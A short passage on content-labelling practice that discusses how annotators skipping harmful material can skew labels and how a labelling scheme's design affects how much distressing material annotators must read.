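Skipping may also change the labels. If annotators with experience of a harm skip it more often, those who remain may judge it differently. A team can check for this by recording skips by category and comparing how annotators who skip and those who don't judge milder examples that both are willing to read.

Dai and colleagues offered their labellers regular in-person meetings to reduce stress. Such support helps after people have read the material, but the labelling scheme determines how much they have to read. Before adding another full pass over a collection, a team could consider whether a second reading of only the flagged or doubtful answers would be enough.
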